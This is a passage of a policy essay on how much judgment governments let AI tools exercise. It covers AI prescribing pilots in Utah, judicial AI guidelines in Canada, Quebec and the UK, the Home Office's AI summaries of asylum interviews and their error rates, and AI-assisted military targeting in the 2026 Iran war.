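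Utah has deliberately moved its line to let AI make more of the judgments, through its pilots of AI prescribing. A state can loosen human review this way in stages. For example, it could let an AI renew prescriptions, then let one prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The second step goes further because a renewal repeats a judgment that a doctor once made, whereas the acne AI would make the first judgment itself.

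The state could limit the possible harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of skin creams. It could then set out in advance how review would loosen.

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterward |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The schedule treats human approval as a way to collect evidence and drops the requirement once that evidence is collected, but the samples are small. If the physician finds no harmful prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 clean cases, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That level of assurance may be enough for a skin cream that causes a rash, but it would be far too weak for a heart drug.

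The weekly sample is instead meant to detect whether the AI gets worse. Suppose the share of bad prescriptions rises to 1 in 100 and the physician checks 20 a week. She would see at least one bad prescription in about 18% of weeks, so she would find the first after five or six weeks on average. The state could shorten that delay by requiring more checks whenever the company changes its model.

The schedule loosens review after a fixed number of patients. It would also be better if a bad result sent the pilot back to the previous stage, because the state would learn more. This method only works where cases are frequent and someone can recognize a mistake. Evacuations, for example, are too rare for a mayor to approve the first 100 personally before loosening review.

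### What judges may hand over

Courts have more experience than most institutions at keeping help separate from judgment, because judges have long had clerks. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary, published the first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) with a preamble headed "No delegation of judicial decision-making". Eleven courts have said that the guidelines shape their judges' approach to generative AI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

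*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) explains that the first edition mainly aimed to raise awareness of the risks, while the second, released on 20 October 2026, encourages judges to use AI in ways that fit judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. The high-risk category is a sensible addition because it lets the guidelines urge more care with tasks that are neither plainly clerical nor plainly judicial, without having to classify them as either.

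Individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they do not have to disclose using a law clerk or a spelling checker. Courts as institutions, however, should disclose which tools they use, how they evaluated them and what safeguards apply. A person who loses a case would then know that the court has a summarizing tool, but not whether the judge used it on her evidence. She would know less than the woman in the SCHUFA case, who at least knew that a score existed. The comparison with clerks is also imperfect, because one model's slant could affect every case in a court.

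Summarizing is the hardest of the ordinary tasks to classify, and it is the subject of Salyzyn's column *Summarize This?* (2026). When a judge asks for a timeline of 600 pages of documents, the result depends on a judgment about what is relevant, as any summary does, even though the request sounds organizational. Two other sets of rules put summaries on opposite sides of the line.

Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines on generative AI in September 2026 that make judging the exclusive responsibility of judges (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026). In March, the newspaper *La Presse* had reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) sets out the rules. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written,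 to do administrative work, and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to reason about the law, analyze or characterize facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft the reasons.

Quebec added two rules for cases that the list doesn't settle. Judges must not use a tool if doing so would have the effect of deciding anything, and when in doubt they should not use it. The first rule is close to the European court's approach because it depends on the output's effect rather than its type. Together they probably exclude summaries of disputed evidence, since it is hard to summarize a witness's account without characterizing the facts. Using a tool to find the passage where a witness mentions a car would be allowed.

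A lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) complains that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly. The complaint has some merit, because even the permitted uses are hard to carry out on current cases. Judges in Quebec don't yet have an approved, secure tool, and under the guidelines they should not put draft judgments or notes on current cases into commercial ones.

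Training materials for British immigration judges encourage them to use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. It can outline a case, index and summarize the parties' evidence, build a timeline, and list the issues in dispute, which judges can then use to fill in a decision template. Judges must not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the judgment. The courts service says the AI plays no part in analyzing or weighing evidence.

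That last claim is hard to accept in full. If an asylum seeker's lawyer raises nine points and the AI lists seven disputed issues, the AI has made a judgment about the other two. Lord Justice Dingemans, who heads the tribunals, said in a training video that judges using the tool arrive at hearings better prepared. That may be true, but they have also read the summary first, and Wang and colleagues found that a summary influences people more when read before the source material.

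The tribunals also let judges use the AI after drafting a decision, to compare the draft with summaries of the evidence and submissions and point out anything the draft fails to address. This is a good use of AI because people easily miss omissions in their own work. Strictly, it is also an evaluation of the judge's reasoning. But if the first summary left out a scar that supports the applicant's account of torture, checking the draft against that summary will not catch the omission. Checking against the original documents would protect applicants better.

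Eastern Eye reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the number a year earlier, and these judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision. By the FDA's reasoning, people with that little time are less likely to go back to the evidence, so the judges are poorly placed to check the summaries the tribunals have given them. But refusing the tool would also do harm, because making an applicant wait two years for a perfect hearing is unjust.

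### What a signature can satisfy

Under nearly all these rules, a person still signs the decision, but the rules differ in how much the signature counts if that person signs without thinking.

| Rule | What it looks at | Is a formal signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Reliance on the output | No, if the result nearly always follows the score |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Type of task and influence on the outcome | No, and for profiling even a careful review doesn't help |
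| FDA's fourth criterion | Ability to check the basis | No, but careless signing doesn't end the exemption |
| Illinois, treatment plans | Type of output, then approval | Not on paper, but usually in practice |
| Illinois, therapeutic conversation | Type of output | No |
| Acne prescribing example, first 100 patients | Approval of each prescription | Not in principle, but usually in practice |
| Quebec and UK judges | Type of task given to the AI | No, but the signature can hide a breach |

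A signature works best where the rule requires approval. Illinois requires the therapist to review a treatment plan as well as approve it, but the file will show only that she signed, as with the insurer's claims. European regulators recognized this problem early. Their joint guidelines on Article 22, finished in 2018, say that a company can't avoid the article by adding a token human reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. That is the right standard, but a company can formally meet it even if its reviewers approve every decision.

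A Quebec judge who has an AI draft her reasons breaks the guidelines, even if she reads them carefully before signing. She would have signed the judgment anyway, so her signature doesn't show what the AI did. The courts could learn more by keeping a record of each request to the tool. An approved institutional system could do this automatically, but a judge's private account could not. These records would be sensitive because they would show a judge's half-formed thoughts about an ongoing case.

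A legal test based on whether people rely on an AI is much harder to get around than one based on a signature, but measuring reliance takes many similar decisions. Banks make thousands of loan decisions, so a court could learn that a low score almost always means a refusal. If a mayor evacuates a town once on an AI's forecast, that decision doesn't show whether she would have overruled a bad forecast. For rare decisions, lawmakers can only use rules about the type of output and the ability to check it. The FDA's version is the better model for a town, because staff can test before a storm whether the mayor can trace a forecast to the gauge readings. They can also give her a forecast with a planted mistake to see whether she does trace it.

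## Government systems meant to inform officials and not to decide

Britain already runs a large AI system under roughly this restriction. The Home Office, the country's interior ministry, gives caseworkers who decide asylum claims two AI tools. One summarizes interviews with applicants, and the other searches and summarizes information about the countries they fled. Neither tool recommends whether to accept a claim, and a caseworker makes every decision.

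An asylum applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution. The caseworker considers the applicant's interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office's notes on the applicant's country. One AI tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcript. Another, Asylum Policy Search, is a chatbot that uses the country notes to answer questions such as whether gay men face violence in a particular place. Both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now more than two years old, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group. The group, a British digital rights organization, wants the tools suspended.

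### The pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on small trials that ran between May and December 2024. Each took place in two offices and compared caseworkers who had the AI tool being tested with others who didn't. The Home Office chose the offices because they were available.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
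| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analyzed | 26 | 39 |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, so caseworkers took about 72 minutes without summaries and about 49 with them.

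Of the users who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% (11 people) thought it gave them the right amount of information. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each fact came from. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because these references were missing.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later checked a sample of the decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision.

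This design could detect a large time saving, and it would probably have detected a tool that made decisions much worse. It could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad summary, because the specialists had removed the bad ones they found. The finding about decision quality applies to a tool whose output is all checked by an expert, but the Home Office later adopted a different arrangement.

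The pilot was also too small to detect a modest fall in quality. In the wider system, about half of asylum decisions met the Home Office's standard that year. If the same was true in the pilot, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups, even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases. Reviewers checked only a sample, so chance could have produced an even larger gap.

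Much smaller changes would matter. The 23 minutes of caseworker time saved on each case are worth perhaps £10. An asylum appeal costs around £4,000, according to a newspaper report cited in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on the two tools. One extra appeal in every 400 cases would cancel the saving, before counting any harm to the applicant. The pilot could not have detected a change that small.

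The caseworkers' impression that the summaries hadn't influenced them is also weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues found that people are bad at telling whether a summary has swayed them.

The scores themselves may be unreliable. The Home Office grades decisions from 1 to 5 with a tool called Calibre, and counts a decision as satisfactory if it has only minor errors. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), Britain's borders inspectorate calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's own analysis put the figure at 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are also supposed to check the technical specialists' work. When they checked specialists' work on decisions in the year to March 2025, which included the pilots, they rated only 28% of it satisfactory. Such specialists decided which pilot summaries were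 good enough to use, so the 9% figure is also uncertain.

A better experiment would give two groups of caseworkers the same transcripts and summaries, except that one group's summaries would omit an important fact. The researchers would then count how many decision letters in each group took account of that fact. The cases would have to be closed or invented, since nobody should plant mistakes in a real asylum claim.

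### Where the 23 minutes came from

Ministers say that the summaries save 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the pilot measured this saving during transcript review. He concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The barristers had made much the same argument in their legal opinion in March.

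Suppose a caseworker spends five minutes on the summary and then reads the transcript at her usual pace. The review will take 77 minutes, five more than without AI. To finish in 49 minutes, she has to get through the transcript in 44 minutes instead of 72. She could skip pages, skim, or read faster because she already knows the story. Even reading faster has a risk, because after reading the summary she expects certain parts of the story.

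The Home Office says the tool is partly for refreshing a caseworker's memory of a case. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of decision-makers said their units always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. Someone who heard the applicant's story last week may only need a reminder, so the summary might replace only a second look at the evidence. That would be less worrying than replacing the first look, but it would still carry a risk, because in Sim, Eiger and Kohno's experiment a wrong summary distorted people's memory of something they had seen for themselves.

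The caseworkers also logged their own times, so the saving may be smaller than 23 minutes. The Home Office could resolve much of this uncertainty by recording which pages of the transcript each caseworker opened and for how long. Without that record, the most cautious interpretation of the pilot is that some caseworkers read the summary in place of part of the transcript, though nobody knows how much they skipped.

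### Checks after the rollout

The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all its asylum decision-makers by July 2025 and began using the summaries across asylum casework on 27 April 2026. Specialists now check a few summaries instead of reading each one first. The public knows the results only through freedom-of-information disclosures, which the Open Rights Group and Illingworth both cite.

By the end of July, specialists had checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%). The disclosed figures do not account for the other 19. Summaries that fail, or that somebody flags, go to a second review. Of the 56 that had a second review, 30 failed it.

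The Open Rights Group contrasts the 22% failure rate with the pilot's 9%. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate is probably between 16% and 28%, so the difference is too large to be chance. But the Home Office hasn't disclosed how it picked them, and the two checks used different standards. The second reviews also suggest that specialists often disagree about what counts as a bad summary. Counting only the 30 summaries that failed twice gives a rate of 15%, which is still higher than the pilot's.

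The way specialists score summaries is more troubling than the failure rate. According to the disclosure that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. One of the form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts in the interview, but a low relevance score can't by itself fail a summary.

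So a summary that left out an applicant's account of torture could pass, as long as the rest was accurate and the specialist found it useful for orientation. A sensible specialist would probably call such a summary useless, so some summaries with omissions will fail for that reason. But the pilot's specialists removed summaries for missing information, and it is hard to see why the Home Office would weaken the rule once it had stopped checking every summary.

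The Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered about 0.3% of summaries, based on roughly 70,000 cases in four months. There were probably fewer summaries than that, since the tool went live only at the end of April and some cases may not have needed one. But even if there were 10,000, specialists would have checked only 2%. The pilot kept bad summaries from reaching caseworkers. Checking so few can't do that, though it can show how common bad summaries are. If between 15% and 22% are faulty, about one in every five to seven summaries a caseworker gets will be faulty.

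Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which Illingworth says received seven reports in four months. At a 15% failure rate, 10,000 summaries would include 1,500 bad ones. Illingworth notes that busy people often don't report problems, so the seven reports are weak evidence of how many summaries were bad. But so few reports make it doubtful that caseworkers' vigilance can replace the specialists' checks.

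The policy search tool looks better in one respect. In the pilot, users said it gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries, so they could look up the source. But the country notes are condensed from other reports, and Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) criticizes the tool for producing "summaries of summaries". For example, if the notes keep 90% of the relevant facts and the tool keeps 90% of those, the caseworker sees 81% of them.

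In April 2026 the Home Office told Parliament that specialists were still testing this tool. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from the immigration law network EIN, reports that the testing had stopped by August. It also reports that the Home Office had made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month on average since April than in the same period of 2025, and that the time between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all explain those changes, so they don't show that AI slowed anything down. But the minutes saved in the pilot haven't yet produced a visible gain for the whole system.

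### The legal opinion and the ministers' reply

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote the opinion for the Open Rights Group. Their central point is that both Home Office tools write new text, whereas an index would only point to existing text. The tools therefore "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that the law requires the caseworker to consider. If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits something important, the decision may be unlawful even though the AI did not make it.

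The barristers also argue that applicants have a right to know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims and to see the summaries, and that keeping this from them is probably unlawful. A campaign group commissioned this argument, and a court could disagree with it. But the account of how a summary affects a decision is persuasive however a court rules.

The opinion instead suggests a tool that labels the transcript. It might flag paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as mentioning torture, and the caseworker would then read the applicant's own words. The tool can still miss a relevant paragraph, but errors of wording and emphasis are much less likely, and it can't save time by replacing the evidence with a summary. For decisions this serious, that is a good reason to allow retrieval but not summaries, which is a stricter rule than limiting AI to explaining and summarizing.

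The barristers suggest that AI might be better used to assess straightforward claims, where the applicant clearly qualifies, and point to Canada as an example. That would give the AI more of the judgment than the Home Office does now. It could still be safer, provided that a person took over every doubtful case, because a mistaken approval doesn't send anyone back to be tortured. Limiting AI to explaining and summarizing would rule out this use but allow the summaries, even though they can contribute to a wrongful refusal.

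The government's reply has been consistent. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible, said it was "not possible" for decision-makers to use the summary tool to decide a claim, and that they must first read all the evidence specific to the claimant. In October a Home Office spokesperson repeated that the tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe* (2026).

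The tool gives no verdict, but a caseworker can still make up her mind from the summary and then glance through the transcript. The duty to read everything is the real safeguard, since someone who reads the transcript properly can notice what the summary left out. Norris said that quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents. A reviewer may struggle to tell this from the file, because a caseworker who skimmed the transcript can cite it as easily as one who studied it. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* says that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's text against the source.

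The applicant is best placed to spot an omission because they know what happened. Illingworth notes that applicants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary. In another answer, Norris said that the Home Office doesn't give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI hadn't changed this. Showing applicants the summary would take time, and many would need an interpreter or a lawyer to use it. It would still be the most promising check on omissions, because it doesn't depend on the caseworker or another AI.

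Outsiders can't check much either. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom-of-information disputes, decided that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspectorate has asked the Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while planning next year's inspections, but the inspectorate hasn't said whether it will inspect them.

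### Caseworkers with targets to meet

How carefully people read the transcript depends on how much time and experience they have. Tuckett's report, which covers the period before the summaries went live everywhere, describes a workforce short of both. Of 252 decision-makers surveyed, 84% said senior managers prioritized the quantity of their work, 2% said quality, and most of the rest said both. About 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Staff were leaving at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job, and 44% of those surveyed had received no mentoring.

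Limiting AI to providing information assumes that the people who receive it will make the judgments themselves. But a caseworker who is behind on her target has good reason to stop at the summary, and may treat it as permission to do less judging. The Home Office could cause this without automating any decisions, just by giving busy caseworkers a shorter document.

The same facts can also support the tools, though. Asylum decisions were often poor before the summaries were introduced. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 didn't contain enough evidence to decide on. An exhausted caseworker reading a long transcript can miss things that a decent summary would have included. The pilot was too small to rule out either an improvement of that kind or a decline.

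Tuckett's inspectors also found evidence that some staff had gone beyond the approved tools and improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. If a ministry has trouble keeping AI to an approved role, even though it can choose its own software and discipline its staff, a rule for the general public would be far harder to enforce.

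Applicants who lose can appeal to the immigration tribunals, whose judges may also be reading AI summaries. But at a hearing, unlike in the first decision, the applicant's lawyer can tell the judge what a summary missed.

### Human approval at the speed of war

Military targeting shows what happens to human judgment when people must make far more decisions in far less time. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

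That is one target every 86 seconds. To give each target the 49 minutes that a Home Office caseworker spent on one transcript with a summary, the military would have needed about 34 people reviewing targets at all times. It could have found 34 people, so the pace alone doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the targets properly. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war began, though the facts can change between an early review and the strike.

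One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

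Because its causes are disputed, Minab is not proof that an AI picked the wrong target. But if outdated intelligence was to blame, human approval would have offered little protection. An officer reviewing a target based on an old record may see nothing wrong without newer information. At one target every 86 seconds, few officers could find that information unless someone had already gathered it for them.

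Governments still describe human involvement as if it were a safeguard in itself. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

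Even if the agreement were put in writing, it would leave unclear how much human involvement it requires. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets with one signature is involved in every resulting strike. A stricter rule might limit how many targets one person can approve in an hour, or require someone to check recent intelligence before each strike. Either requirement would slow an army down, and neither country could easily tell whether the other was complying.
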